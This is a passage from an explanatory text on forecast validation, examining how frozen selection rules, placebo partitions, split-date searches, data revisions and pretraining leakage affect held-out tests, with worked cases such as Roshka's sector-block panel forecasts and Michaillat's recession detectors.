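The analyst also has to choose a selection rule, such as taking the candidate with the highest average, requiring four winning years out of five, or averaging the best three candidates. Choosing the rule by its held-out results would spoil the test, just as choosing a partition that way would. Instead, the analyst can split the selection period in two, apply each rule to the older part, and score the resulting choice on the newer part.

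*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) scores such choices in two ways. Selection accuracy is how often the rule picks the candidate that turns out best, and regret is how much larger the error of its pick is than that of the best candidate. The paper compares ways of choosing among ten neural networks on 11 datasets, with three runs each. One method validated every network on the latest data of each series, and another on series left out of a random training sample. When all series were available for the choice, validating on the latest data found the best network in 11 of 33 cases, compared with 15 for validating on left-out series. But its regret was about half as large (0.012 against 0.025), because its wrong picks were closer to the best network on average. Regret is usually the more useful measure for a forecaster.

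#### TW3Cast

In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) tested their selection rules this way before freezing anything. Their system is a table, called a router, that assigns forecasters to 97 configurations of GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. Each configuration combines a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast horizon. The forecasters are large pretrained models, versions of them fine-tuned on particular data ("specialists"), and averages of several models.

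For each configuration, Thierry and Rochet cut between 100 and 600 test windows from the end of the training data. A tournament scores six pretrained or publicly fine-tuned models on these windows and usually uses the winner. They add a specialist to the table if it beats the tournament on the same windows.

They tested each selection rule by using it to choose a forecaster on the older windows and scoring that choice on the newer ones, over hundreds of random draws. They used the results to set several thresholds. For example, a model that had already trained on the series in question has to win by 12%, because that training inflates its backtest score. If an average of the two largest types of model comes within 5% of the winner, the system uses the average, since such a narrow win is usually noise. They then froze the table, though fixed safeguards can still replace a forecaster in a single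 window if it does badly on that window's recent history.

The table below gives average ranks by forecast error among the 130 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard in September 2026, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All 97 configurations | The 27 assigned to the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| Tournament alone | 38.0 | 19.8 |
| Full router | 19.4 | 19.7 |

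The tournament did worse than a single strong model when used on all 97 configurations. It did much better than that model on the 27 configurations that the router assigned to it, so the assignment was informative. On 69 of the other 70, the specialist or average listed in the table beat the tournament.

However, the fall from 38.0 to 19.4 overstates the value of selection. The full router also had specialists that the tournament lacked, so the comparison reflects both better forecasters and better choices. Errors on the leaderboard are also close together, so a small improvement can change a rank substantially. On those 70 configurations, the median reduction in error was only 2.0%, but the average rank improved from about 45 to about 19.

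Thierry and Rochet report that they did not tune any threshold on the official test results. They call this protection procedural, since it depends on their having followed the procedure. They also point out that both levels of selection assume the near future resembles the recent past. An abrupt change just after the training data end would invalidate both the choice of forecasters and the test of the rules.

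#### Thirty-four ways to choose a recession detector

Michaillat repeated this kind of test over half a century, using classifiers that combine the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate into one indicator. The stated probability of a recession rises from 0 to 100% as the indicator climbs from a lower threshold to an upper one. Of 95,832 ways to build the indicator, 1,028 detect all 15 US recessions from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm, so their records give no reason to prefer one over another.

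Michaillat therefore compared 34 selection methods. One takes the classifier with the widest margin between its thresholds, and another takes the one that reached 100% soonest on average in past recessions. For each of seven test windows, every method chose among the classifiers that were perfect on earlier data. The score adds up how far the classifier's probability fell short of 100% in each month of the next recession, so lower scores are better. A classifier that gives 60% in one month and 100% afterwards scores 0.4. At the start of each new window, the algorithm adopted the method with the best average score over the windows completed so far.

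The table shows how each adopted method did in the window that followed. The last two columns are calculated from the scores of all 34 methods.

| Start of window | Windows completed | Method adopted | Score in the new window | Average of all 34 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1 | Widest margin | 7.94 | 5.46 | 26th |
| 1985 | 2 | Five soonest to 100% | 1.54 | 3.24 | 3rd |
| 1995 | 3 | Soonest to 100% | 1.35 | 3.56 | 1st |
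| 2005 | 4 | Soonest to 100% | 4.25 | 6.40 | 1st |
| 2015 | 5 | Soonest to 100% | 1.13 | 1.48 | 8th |
| 2022 | 6 | Soonest to 100% | 6.96 | 6.78 | 25th |

The adopted methods averaged 3.86 over the six windows, compared with 4.49 for a method picked at random. The 1978 choice was poor and rested on a single recession, in which the winner led the runner-up by only 0.13.

The choice made in 2022 failed for a different reason. Every earlier window had scored the methods only on months inside recessions, so the ranking favoured fast detection and took no account of false alarms. The next episode was the labour market slowdown of 2023–2024, which the NBER did not call a recession, so the score for that window added up the probability of a false alarm. For the adopted classifier, that total reached 100% in July 2024.

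That one window also affects the final ranking. Across all seven windows, the seven methods that look for the earliest first warning rank last, mainly because they scored between 15 and 23 in the slowdown. Before the slowdown, they ranked in the middle. Michaillat also notes that the exercise is out of sample only in a limited sense, because the author knew the full history before designing it.

The study also compares keeping one classifier throughout (a frozen structure) with re-running the same selection algorithm before each window (a frozen rule). The 1978 classifier detected all six recessions from 1980 to 2020, but its recession probability took 7.8 months on average to reach 100%, against 4.8 months under the frozen rule. In the slowdown, though, the 1978 classifier's probability peaked at 42%. A classifier frozen in 1995 would have given the same probabilities up to 2025 as the frozen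 rule, because the algorithm selected that classifier every time from then on.

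## What happened when a partition chosen before 2015 was tested on 2015–2024?

A partition that Roshka chose using forecasts for 2010–2014 beat the global benchmark in every year from 2015 to 2024, with an average R² gain of 0.050. The study, released in April 2026, reports each chosen block's results for both periods, so readers can check how much of the early gain lasted. The test is not clean because Roshka had already explored the 2015–2024 data before choosing anything from the earlier years.

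### The panel and the two-stage forecast

The panel covers 84 quarters, from 2005 to 2025. Eleven of its 93 series are macroeconomic or institutional, including the price of Brent crude oil and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. The other 82 belong to US firms: 23 diversified, 15 technology, 12 energy, 12 industrial, 10 healthcare and 10 financial. Each quarter, Roshka divides each firm's capital expenditure by its assets and ranks the firms on the result. Each firm's series is its percentile rank, so a firm at 0.90 invests more relative to its assets than about 90% of the others. Roshka also rescales the macroeconomic series to run from 0 to 1.

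The forecast for series i is

ŷᵢ(t+1) = mᵢ + ρ · (yᵢ(t) − mᵢ) + [U A Uᵀ r(t)]ᵢ

The first two terms are the simple model from the opening example. Here mᵢ is the average of series i over the training window, and ρ is a single persistence, about 0.6, estimated on all 93 series. Econometricians call this stage a pooled first-order autoregression, or pooled AR(1).

The last term is the second stage. It corrects the first-stage forecast using what has just happened to related series, in four steps:

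1. Compute r(t), the residuals: how far each series in the block came out above or below its first-stage forecast this quarter.
2. Multiply by Uᵀ, which compresses the residuals into a few numbers. The columns of U come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns in which the residuals most often move together.
3. Multiply by A, which projects those numbers one quarter ahead. Roshka estimates A by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.
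4. Multiply by U, which turns the projected numbers back into a correction for every series. The subscript i picks out the correction for series i.

In an invented example, a block has two firms and one pattern, U = (0.6, 0.8), with A = 0.5. This quarter the firms were 0.05 and 0.10 above their first-stage forecasts. Compressing these errors with U gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.11. Multiplying by A projects this to 0.055, and multiplying that by U gives corrections of 0.033 and 0.044 for the two firms. If the first firm is now at 0.60 and its average is 0.50, its first-stage forecast is 0.56 and its final forecast is 0.56 + 0.033 = 0.593.

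The penalty in step 3 matters because, with eight patterns, A has 64 coefficients, and the five-year training window provides only about 20 quarters to estimate them. A global version without the penalty scored an R² of 0.577, worse than the 0.594 from fitting a separate AR(1) to every series with no second stage.

The partition affects only the second stage. In the benchmark, all 93 series share one A and one U with eight patterns. In the partitioned version, each chosen block has its own A and its own U with two to four patterns, and any series outside those blocks keeps the global correction. Both versions use the same ρ.

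### The exploratory result

Roshka first compared models on 2015–2024. The exploratory partition had three local blocks: the diversified firms, the technology and healthcare firms merged into one block, and the macroeconomic and institutional series. The 34 energy, industrial and financial firms stayed with the global second stage.

| Model | R², 2015–2024 | Gain over benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Common ρ, no second stage | 0.591 | −0.039 |
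| Separate ρ for each block, no second stage | 0.611 | −0.019 |
| Common ρ, global second stage (benchmark) | 0.630 | |
| Separate ρ and separate second stage for each block | 0.661 | +0.031 |
| Common ρ, local second stage, ridge only | 0.669 | +0.039 |
| Common ρ, local second stage, PCA and ridge | 0.677 | +0.047 |

The best model won in all ten years. It reduced the typical error from 0.176 to 0.164, about 1.2 percentile points. Most of the improvement came from the technology and healthcare firms, whose R² rose from 0.681 to 0.808. For the diversified firms, adding the global correction as a second stage lowered R² from 0.415 to 0.392, while adding a local one instead raised it to 0.449.

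Removing a harmful correction isn't enough to explain the gain, though. When Roshka switched off the second stage for the three local blocks and kept it for the rest, R² fell to 0.599.

The opening example gave each block its own ρ. In the table, separate values of ρ helped when there was no second stage but hurt when each block had a local one. Roshka's explanation is that the residuals left by a common ρ contain information that the local second stage can use. The two local adjustments also seem partly redundant, since a local second stage adds 0.086 to a model with a common ρ but only 0.050 to one with separate values.

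The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.661 when Roshka fitted it to each series separately, without blocks. The partition beat that model by 0.016.

### Choosing on 2010–2014

Roshka scored ten candidate blocks on each year from 2010 to 2014, training on the five years before it. Seven passed the four-of-five rule, which also requires a positive average gain. Roshka then kept that selection fixed and forecast the held-out years, 2015–2024, still re-estimating every coefficient each quarter.

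The next table compares each chosen block's early gain with its gain in the later decade when it was the only local block. Both sets of figures use a five-year training window, and both appear to measure the change in R² for the whole panel. For example, the merged technology and healthcare block had an early gain of 0.034, which is much closer to its later gain on the whole panel (0.031) than to its later gain on its own firms (0.127).

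| Chosen block | Series | Gain, 2010–2014 | Years won | Gain, 2015–2024 | Years won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and healthcare | 25 | +0.034 | 5 of 5 | +0.031 | 10 of 10 |
| Diversified | 23 | +0.018 | 5 of 5 | +0.014 | 8 of 10 |
| Technology | 15 | +0.007 | 4 of 5 | +0.014 | 10 of 10 |
| Industrials and energy | 24 | +0.006 | 5 of 5 | +0.001 | 6 of 10 |
| Macroeconomic and institutional | 11 | +0.005 | 4 of 5 | +0.002 | 9 of 10 |
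| Industrials | 12 | +0.003 | 4 of 5 | +0.001 | 6 of 10 |
| Financials | 10 | +0.001 | 4 of 5 | +0.002 | 5 of 10 |

Five of the seven gains shrank. Three blocks (financials, industrials, and industrials with energy) would have failed the seven-of-ten rule that Roshka used in the exploratory analysis. This is unsurprising because the four-of-five rule passes nearly one in five worthless candidates. Still, the three blocks with the largest early gains also had the largest later gains of the seven.

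Three candidates were also rejected on the early data. Healthcare and energy each won only three of the five years, and their later gains were +0.001 and −0.003. The third, a single block of all 82 firms, had a negative average gain in 2010–2014 but gained +0.016 in 2015–2024 and won eight of those years.

That reversal did little harm, because the chosen blocks did much better than the block of all firms. But it complicates the explanation of the headline gain. A local model for all the firms together achieved about a third of the exploratory gain in 2015–2024, even though it doesn't separate any sectors. It differs from the benchmark mainly in leaving out 11 series and using four patterns instead of eight.

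### What exactly was frozen?

The seven chosen blocks do not form a partition, because the technology firms and the industrial firms each appear in two blocks. Each firm needs a single forecast, so for these firms one block has to take precedence over the other.

Roshka's figures make it possible to work out which did. If blocks don't overlap, each one reduces the squared errors of different series, and all the reductions are divided by the same total. The gain of a partition is therefore the sum of its blocks' separate gains, apart from rounding. The exploratory partition fits: 0.031 + 0.014 + 0.002 = 0.047. So does a variant in which the 34 remaining firms also get a local model. That change on its own lowers R² by 0.004, and the variant's gain is +0.043. (Roshka calls the match between the two differences a coincidence, but it follows from the arithmetic.)

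The test almost certainly used five blocks, although Roshka describes a seven-block partition. If the merged blocks take precedence, the frozen partition has five blocks, and their later gains sum to 0.031 + 0.014 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.050, exactly the reported figure. If the single sectors take precedence, healthcare and energy remain separate blocks and the sum is only 0.031.

These five blocks cover all 93 series, so no series keeps the global second stage. The exploratory partition left 34 firms with the global model. Because the held-out test used a different partition, it cannot support Roshka's separate claim that the global model is adequate for those firms.

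It means little that the held-out gain of +0.050 is larger than the exploratory gain of +0.047, a comparison Roshka emphasises, because both figures come from the same ten years and the three exploratory blocks account for 0.047 of the 0.050. The other 0.003 comes from the financials block and the merged industrials and energy block. The early data add evidence that an analyst at the end of 2014, given these ten candidates and this rule, would have picked all three exploratory blocks.

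A more useful baseline is the frozen partition's own measured gain in the period when Roshka chose it, which sums to 0.064 over the same five blocks. The later gain was a little under four-fifths of that. Selection bias would produce some loss, but noise alone could also produce a difference this large between the five early years and the ten later ones.

### Choices that came from the later decade

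The held-out test can't control for the freedom to decide which candidates to consider, although Roshka presents it as doing so. The ten candidates came from the exploratory analysis of 2015–2024, and only the choice among them relied on earlier data.

More than half of the held-out gain comes from one merged block, technology with healthcare. In the later decade that block gained 0.031, while technology alone gained 0.014 and healthcare alone 0.001. Roshka attributes this to investment patterns that research-intensive firms share, which is plausible. The list contains two of the 15 pairs that six sectors can form. An analyst in 2014 might well have thought of pairing technology with healthcare, but might also have tried other pairs or none.

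If the list had contained no merged sectors, the same rule would have chosen the diversified, technology, financial, industrial and macroeconomic blocks. Their later gains sum to 0.033, about two-thirds of the held-out gain obtained with the merged blocks. This is probably the better estimate of what an analyst could have achieved in 2014 with an ordinary list of sectors.

Roshka also chose the type of model from the exploratory work, already knowing that, over 2015–2024, a common ρ did better than separate ones and PCA with ridge did better than ridge alone. For the exploratory partition, those two choices improved performance by 0.016 and 0.008, respectively. So although the freeze fixed the blocks before 2015, it could not do the same for the type of model used within them.

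A smaller doubt is whether Roshka fixed the number of patterns in each local block beforehand or took it from the grid search over the test years. The formula sets it at one-fifth of the number of series, with a minimum of two and a maximum of four. Some evidence suggests that the formula came first. Roshka had recorded predictions about the grid in advance, including one that two patterns would beat four when only two years of training data were available. Four patterns won by 0.014, so Roshka does not seem to have known the results when making the predictions. The choice makes little difference in any case, since with three patterns instead of four, the technology and healthcare block would have gained +0.028 instead of +0.031.

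### A thousand random partitions

Roshka ran a placebo test to check whether any division into blocks would have helped. The test shuffled the 93 series at random into blocks of the same sizes as in the exploratory partition and ran the full forecast for 2015–2024 each time. Over 1,000 shuffles, the average gain was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.0065. The exploratory partition's gain of +0.047 was 7.82 standard deviations above that average.

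The best of the 1,000 random partitions gained 0.023. Someone who tried them all on the test years and kept the best would have reported this gain, so it shows roughly how much selection bias could add. The real partition gained twice as much, so a lucky pick from many arbitrary groupings is a poor explanation for the exploratory result.

None of the 1,000 random partitions matched the real one, which gives a p-value of at most about 0.001. The z-score shouldn't be converted into a probability using the normal curve, because large gains may be more common than that curve implies. The best random partition was about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.2.

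Randomly shuffling all the series scatters the macroeconomic ones among the firms, which may make the random partitions easy to beat. In a second placebo test, Roshka kept the macroeconomic and institutional series apart from the firms and shuffled only the firms between sectors. The real partition still performed far better, with a z-score of 7.25, so the assignment of firms to sectors matters too. Neither test compares sectors with other sensible groupings, such as by persistence.

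Placebo partitions don't always give this result. In *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024) studied forecasts that have to add up, such as regional forecasts of tourist nights that must sum to the forecast for Australia. Adding subtotals for groups of series can make such forecasts more accurate. To test whether it matters which series go into each subtotal, the researchers built 100 random "twins" of each grouping by shuffling the series while keeping the number and sizes of the groups.

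For the tourism data, the existing grouping by region and purpose of travel was significantly better than 68 of its twins and statistically indistinguishable from the other 32. For US deaths by cause, the standard medical grouping was indistinguishable from most of its twins, and three were significantly better. The best grouping a clustering algorithm found there ranked near the middle of its own twins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the extra subtotals, not from grouping similar series.

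The contrast may arise because a random subtotal still adds a forecast to combine with the rest, while a random block in Roshka's design takes series away from a model with more data. The random block therefore tends to make forecasts worse unless its members have something in common.

### Missing firms, rescaled series and late filings

Roshka's panel is balanced, so it includes only firms with records through 2025, and nobody in 2014 could have known which firms those would be. The resulting survivorship bias can be large in studies of a strategy's performance. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured it for an index of small Indian companies. A simulated strategy earned 26.17% a year when tested on the 252 current members and 21.23% on all 1,437 stocks that had belonged to the index during the nine-year study period. The stocks missing from the current index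 included bankrupt companies but also some that had grown too large for it.

Survivorship bias affects a gain in R² less than a return, because both models forecast the same surviving firms. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) similarly argues that the bias raises the returns of its six strategies but does not change their ranking. The strategies were tested on companies that were in the S&P 500 at the end of the sample.

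That is true only if the missing companies would have affected every model equally, and there is reason to doubt this for Roshka's models. A failing firm may cut its investment abruptly, and a local model would pass part of that shock on to the forecasts for other firms in its block. The global model would spread the shock over more firms, so each forecast would change less. The local model's larger adjustment would improve the forecasts if the failure was an early sign of trouble across the sector, and worsen them otherwise. Leaving out the failed firms could therefore bias the gain upward or downward, and measuring that bias would require a panel that included them.

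Roshka tested the rescaling of the seven macroeconomic series. The main analysis subtracts each series' full-sample minimum and divides by its full-sample range. If an interest rate had ranged from 0 to 4 by 2014 and later reached 8, a 2014 value of 2 would be rescaled to 0.25 instead of 0.50, which would reveal the later rise. Hewamalage and colleagues count normalising a whole series before splitting it as data leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also counts scaling or PCA that uses test records as leakage, even when it doesn't use the outcome to be predicted.

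In this design the leak has limited room to do damage. The same rescaling applies at every date, so it doesn't change the shape of a series over time. It changes how large the series' movements are relative to those of the others, and so how much weight the series has in the common ρ, in the PCA patterns and in the final R². Roshka repeated the analysis with a minimum and maximum taken only from data available at each date, and the gain was +0.048. Dropping the macroeconomic and institutional series altogether gave +0.053. (Roshka fits the PCA on training data only.)

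Firms also file their accounts 30 to 45 days after a quarter ends, so a forecaster working on the last day of the quarter would not have the latest figures. To allow for this, Roshka delayed every firm's data by a full quarter, which is longer than the real delay. The partitioned model still beat the benchmark every year, but the gain in R² fell to 0.038 because the benchmark's R² rose from 0.630 to 0.639 while the partitioned model's stayed at 0.677.

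In a last check on the US panel, Roshka moved between one and four firms across block boundaries, picking them in alphabetical order. The gains were between +0.042 and +0.044. The result doesn't depend on exact boundaries, although moving one firm from technology and healthcare to the diversified block reduced the gain by 0.004. These checks, like the first placebo test, concern the exploratory three-block partition, not the frozen one.

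### Other firms and other countries

Results on other US panels were mixed. Local models changed R² by −0.003 on a panel of 146 firms ranked by capital expenditure relative to revenue, and by +0.001 on a panel of 270 series that combined two kinds of ratio. Roshka at first concluded that the method needs a panel with different types of data, such as interest rates alongside firms.

A later check contradicted that. When Roshka ranked firms by capital expenditure relative to assets instead of revenue, again using 146 firms, local models gained 0.018 and did better in all ten years. On a panel of 442 firms, they gained 0.020. Roshka now argues that the gain depends on how much persistence varies across the series. Mixed data reliably have this variation, but some panels of firms have it too.

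However, the two blocks in the 146-firm tests were the first and second halves of the alphabet. This split has no economic meaning, yet one of the tests showed a gain in all ten years, probably because two local models are more flexible than one global model. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) cites a finding by Montero-Manso and Hyndman that even random clusters can improve accuracy, because they increase the overall complexity of the model. Beating a global model every year is therefore not evidence that the blocks are meaningful. Random partitions are a fairer comparison, and the real blocks beat them easily on the 93-series panel. Because the blocks on the revenue panel were alphabetical, the result of −0.003 there is not evidence of how sector blocks would have performed.

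Roshka also applied the method to a panel of 109 British and European series (100 firms and 9 macroeconomic and institutional series), with test years from 2017 to 2024. The technology and healthcare block and the macroeconomic block carried over from the US study, but the length of the training window did not.

| Training window | Average gain | Years won |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +0.044 | 8 of 8 |
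| 3 years | +0.017 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 years | +0.008 | 7 of 8 |
| 8 years | +0.013 | 4 of 6 |

Roshka's main result for this panel is a gain of +0.017 with a three-year window. Roshka chose three years because it gave the strongest test statistic on this panel, so the choice used the same years that served as the test. The stated reason for a shorter window is that the panel is shorter, at 59 quarters instead of 84. With the five-year window inherited from the US study, the gain was +0.008 (p = 0.062). That gain was hard to distinguish from a lucky grouping, since about 18% of random partitions did at least as well, compared with 2% for the three-year window.

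The gain was positive at every window length, which gives the blocks some support. It was largest with the shortest window, and Roshka suggests this is because scarce data degrade estimates of the global patterns more than those of the local ones. A large gain can therefore reflect a poorly estimated benchmark.

Finer blocks gave larger gains over the global model but less convincing placebo results. When Roshka gave each of the six sectors its own block and left out the macroeconomic series, the gain was +0.024, but random partitions with the same block sizes gained more on average.

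Finally, Roshka combined the American and European series into a panel of 202. The gain was 0.030, and the real partition was 9.68 standard deviations above the average random one, the highest z-score in the study. This doesn't independently confirm the US result, because nearly half the series are the original US ones, tested on years that Roshka had already examined.

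## Which information from the later period can slip past the freeze?

Freezing a structure keeps the later results from affecting the selection rule, but information from the later years can still influence the test. The analyst may remember those years, pick the split date after seeing results, use revised figures that weren't available at the time, or test on the same years repeatedly. A pretrained forecasting model may also have been trained on data from those years.

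### Candidates chosen with hindsight

An analyst who lists candidate blocks in 2026 knows that oil prices collapsed after mid-2014 and that large technology firms later invested heavily. Giving energy and technology firms their own blocks then seems natural, even if the analyst has never opened the later data. The selection rule uses only early data, but the list it is applied to already suits the later years.

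Suppose there are 40 worthless candidates, and an analyst with enough hindsight lists only the ten that happen to do best in the held-out period. The selection rule then picks one of the ten. Because early results carry no information about later ones here, the choice is effectively random, and the expected held-out gain is the average of the top ten, about 1.24 standard deviations of the noise in the ten-year average. With yearly noise of 0.02, that is a gain of 0.008 in R², and the freeze removes none of it.

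Real hindsight is weaker than that, and its effect is hard to measure. The closest thing to a measurement is the drop in Roshka's held-out gain from 0.050 to 0.033 without the merged sectors, and hindsight may not explain all of that drop.

One remedy is to generate the candidate groupings mechanically. A program can try all 203 ways of grouping six sectors, or a clustering algorithm can group the series by their behaviour up to 2014. Having more candidates makes the choice on early data noisier but doesn't bias the test on the later decade. The sector labels must also be the ones used in 2014, because classifications change. For example, a widely used one moved Alphabet and Facebook out of technology in 2018. Some hindsight remains, because the analyst still picks the clustering method.

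Another remedy is to register the plan by depositing a dated copy of the candidates, rule and test before running anything. This stops the analyst from changing the plan after seeing the results, but the plan may still reflect what the analyst already knew about the later period when writing it.

### Choosing the split date after seeing the results

Suppose an analyst tests a model on data from 2015 onwards, finds no gain, tries starting in 2012 and then 2017, and reports the best result. Each forecast uses only earlier data, but the analyst has also chosen the split date by its test results.

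Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often this produces a false finding. They compared a benchmark regression with a larger one that adds useless variables, re-estimating both on an expanding window. Their statistic is the total reduction in squared error over the test period, divided by the variance of the errors. Let λ be the share of the record before the split. With one useless variable and errors of constant variance, the statistic in a long record behaves like

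√(1 − λ) · (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln λ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal draws. The two squares cancel on average, which leaves ln λ. This is negative (−0.69 for a split halfway through) because estimating an unnecessary coefficient makes the forecasts slightly worse.

If the split is fixed in advance, the formula gives a valid test, so a useless variable appears to help 5% of the time at the 5% level. The next table shows what happens if the analyst tries every split between 10% and 90% of the record and keeps the most favourable.

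| Useless variables added | False findings at the 1% level | At the 5% level | At the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 15% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22% | 38% |

Late splits cause most of the extra false positives. Searching for a split only between 80% and 90% of the record raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test above 10%. This is probably because moving the split from 80% to 90% discards half of the test data, so the two tests are almost separate attempts, while moving it from 10% to 20% discards only a ninth. Real predictability is easiest to detect with an early split and a long test period, which is another reason to hold out many years.

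As a remedy, Hansen and Timmermann compute a p-value at every split, take the smallest, and compare it with the smallest p-values that useless variables produce in simulations. With one added variable, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model based on the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, seemed to forecast better than the average past return if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value across the start dates tried was 0.034, which was not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. A model based on the dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction.

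Researchers may be tempted to choose the length of a rolling training window in the same way. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists well-known exchange-rate studies with windows ranging from 93 to 216 months. In its simulations with 200 observations, trying every window from 30 to 170 observations and reporting the best result raised the false-positive rate of tests at the 5% level to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the type of test. Trying only five windows still raised it above 13%. Roshka made this kind of choice by picking a three-year window for the European panel because of its strong test statistic.

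Rossi and Inoue propose two tests that cover the whole range of windows. One uses the largest test statistic and the other uses the average, each with its own critical values. When comparing two models, neither of which contains the other, the largest statistic has to exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96.

Openly searching across window lengths can also reveal gains that don't show up with a single arbitrary window. With the usual 120-month window, a model based on interest-rate differences beat the "no change" forecast for the exchange rates of Canada and Italy. The robust tests gave stronger evidence for exchange-rate models overall, mostly from shorter windows.

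These corrections assume a fixed pair of models. In a frozen-choice test, moving the freeze date also changes which partition the rule selects, so the published critical values don't apply. The analyst can still fix the date in advance, or plot the held-out gain for every feasible date to show whether 2015 was a lucky choice.

### Figures that changed after the forecast date

Statistical agencies publish early estimates and revise them for years. A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. An analyst who downloads a series today gets the latest vintage, which may contain information that nobody had at the forecast origin.

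In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later revised the fall to about 8.5%. The simple model from the opening example has an average growth rate of 2% and a persistence of 0.4. It forecasts growth of 2 + 0.4 × (−3.8 − 2) = −0.3% for the next quarter from the first estimate, and −2.2% from the revised figure. Output kept falling, so the second forecast scores better, but it relies on a figure that no forecaster had in January 2009.

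Revisions can also distort the choice of structure. If the revised GDP series is a better guide to firms' investment than the first estimates were, a block that combines GDP and investment will look more useful than it was at the time. In a related finding, Ghysels, Horan and Moench reported in 2018 that macroeconomic data predicted the returns on US government bonds much less well when only the figures available at the time were used.

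The analyst can keep out later revisions by running each forecast on the vintage of its own date, meaning the data as they stood then. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps an archive of vintages for this purpose. The analyst also has to decide beforehand which version of the outcome to score against, since a forecast can be close to the first estimate and far from the final one.

### Testing on the same held-out years again

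Test results from the later decade can slip past the freeze if the analyst uses them to decide when to stop revising. Suppose the frozen partition loses to the benchmark on 2015–2024. The analyst revises it using 2010–2014 data, freezes the new version and tests again, repeating this until the held-out result looks good. Each version comes from early data and has a dated file, but the analyst has used the held-out decade to choose the final one.

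An analyst who runs independent tests of five worthless partitions has a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. That chance grows faster if the analyst studies the results, because they can then combine the blocks that did well in the held-out years. The analyst's own count of attempts may also be too low. Hansen and Timmermann point out that even if every researcher tries only one split date, the research community may have tried many, and earlier results influence what the next researcher does. The same applies to partitions of any well-known panel.

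Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed a remedy in 2015, the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and instead submits questions to a program, such as "what is the gain of this partition?" The program computes the answer on both periods. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the selection period, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer. It adds random noise to both the threshold and the held-out answer. After returning a fixed number of held-out answers, the program stops answering questions.

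For example, with a threshold of 0.02, a partition that gained 0.025 early and 0.018 later gets the answer 0.025. A partition that gained 0.030 early and lost 0.010 later gets an answer near −0.010. The analyst learns about the held-out period mainly when a structure has overfitted, and the noise hides the exact later result.

Dwork and co-authors tested the reusable holdout on data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time in the long run. When they repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to select variables, the resulting classifier scored about 63% on that same holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

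The method suits thousands of independent observations better than ten yearly gains. Noise large enough to hide a single year's result would also hide a gain of 0.02. For a short economic record, a more practical approach is to log every look at the later data, or to experiment on 2015–2019 and leave 2020–2024 untouched until one final test.

### Pretrained models that trained on the held-out years

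A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many series so that analysts can apply it to new ones without refitting. At a 2014 forecast origin, the model's inputs may stop in 2014 while its training data run to 2024. Even if an analyst freezes the choice of such a model, its coefficients still depend on the held-out years.

The training data may include the test series itself (direct leakage) or related series from the same dates (indirect leakage). *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) documents several cases of direct leakage. In one, a benchmark accidentally included three datasets that the pretrained models TimesFM, UniTS and TTM had already trained on. Another paper compared models on an electricity dataset that was in the training data of every pretrained model it tested.

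#### How much does leakage help?

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, looked for an effect of contamination in daily rainfall records. They matched 299 stretches of US rain gauge data, value by value, to the training files of Chronos, Amazon's forecasting model. They then compared Chronos's errors on these stretches with its errors on 300 others from the same years and network, taken from gauges that were not in the training files.

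Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, probably because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, the data were consistent with an advantage from training of at most 5.2% of the error measure, or 5.7% when the analysis allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. These limits apply only to the benefit of training on a gauge's own record. Chronos had also trained on other records of the same weather, and this indirect leakage could have improved its forecasts for both groups of gauges.

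In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in the training data. Forecasts of the planted series became measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except that Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training covered each day of the gauge records only about once, which may explain why the advantage was so small.

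Leakage can matter much more in other datasets. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted a Canadian icebreaker's fuel use from readings taken every second. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an R² of 0.99 when they split the readings at random and −0.36 when they split them by date. The random split leaks neighbouring readings, as in the Los Angeles air-quality example, but here the neighbours are only a second or two apart. Penalised linear models, which are less able to memorise individual readings, did better with the split by date.

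#### Models trained up to different years

In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training date more directly. They used five small financial forecasting models. Another team had trained a separate version of each model for every year, using data up to the end of that year. For a forecast of returns in 2010, the version trained through 2009 is the latest with no training data from the forecast period. Chen and colleagues compared it with versions trained through 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving each the same past returns as input. The models forecast returns on the US and 13 other stock markets, in excess of short-term interest rates, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

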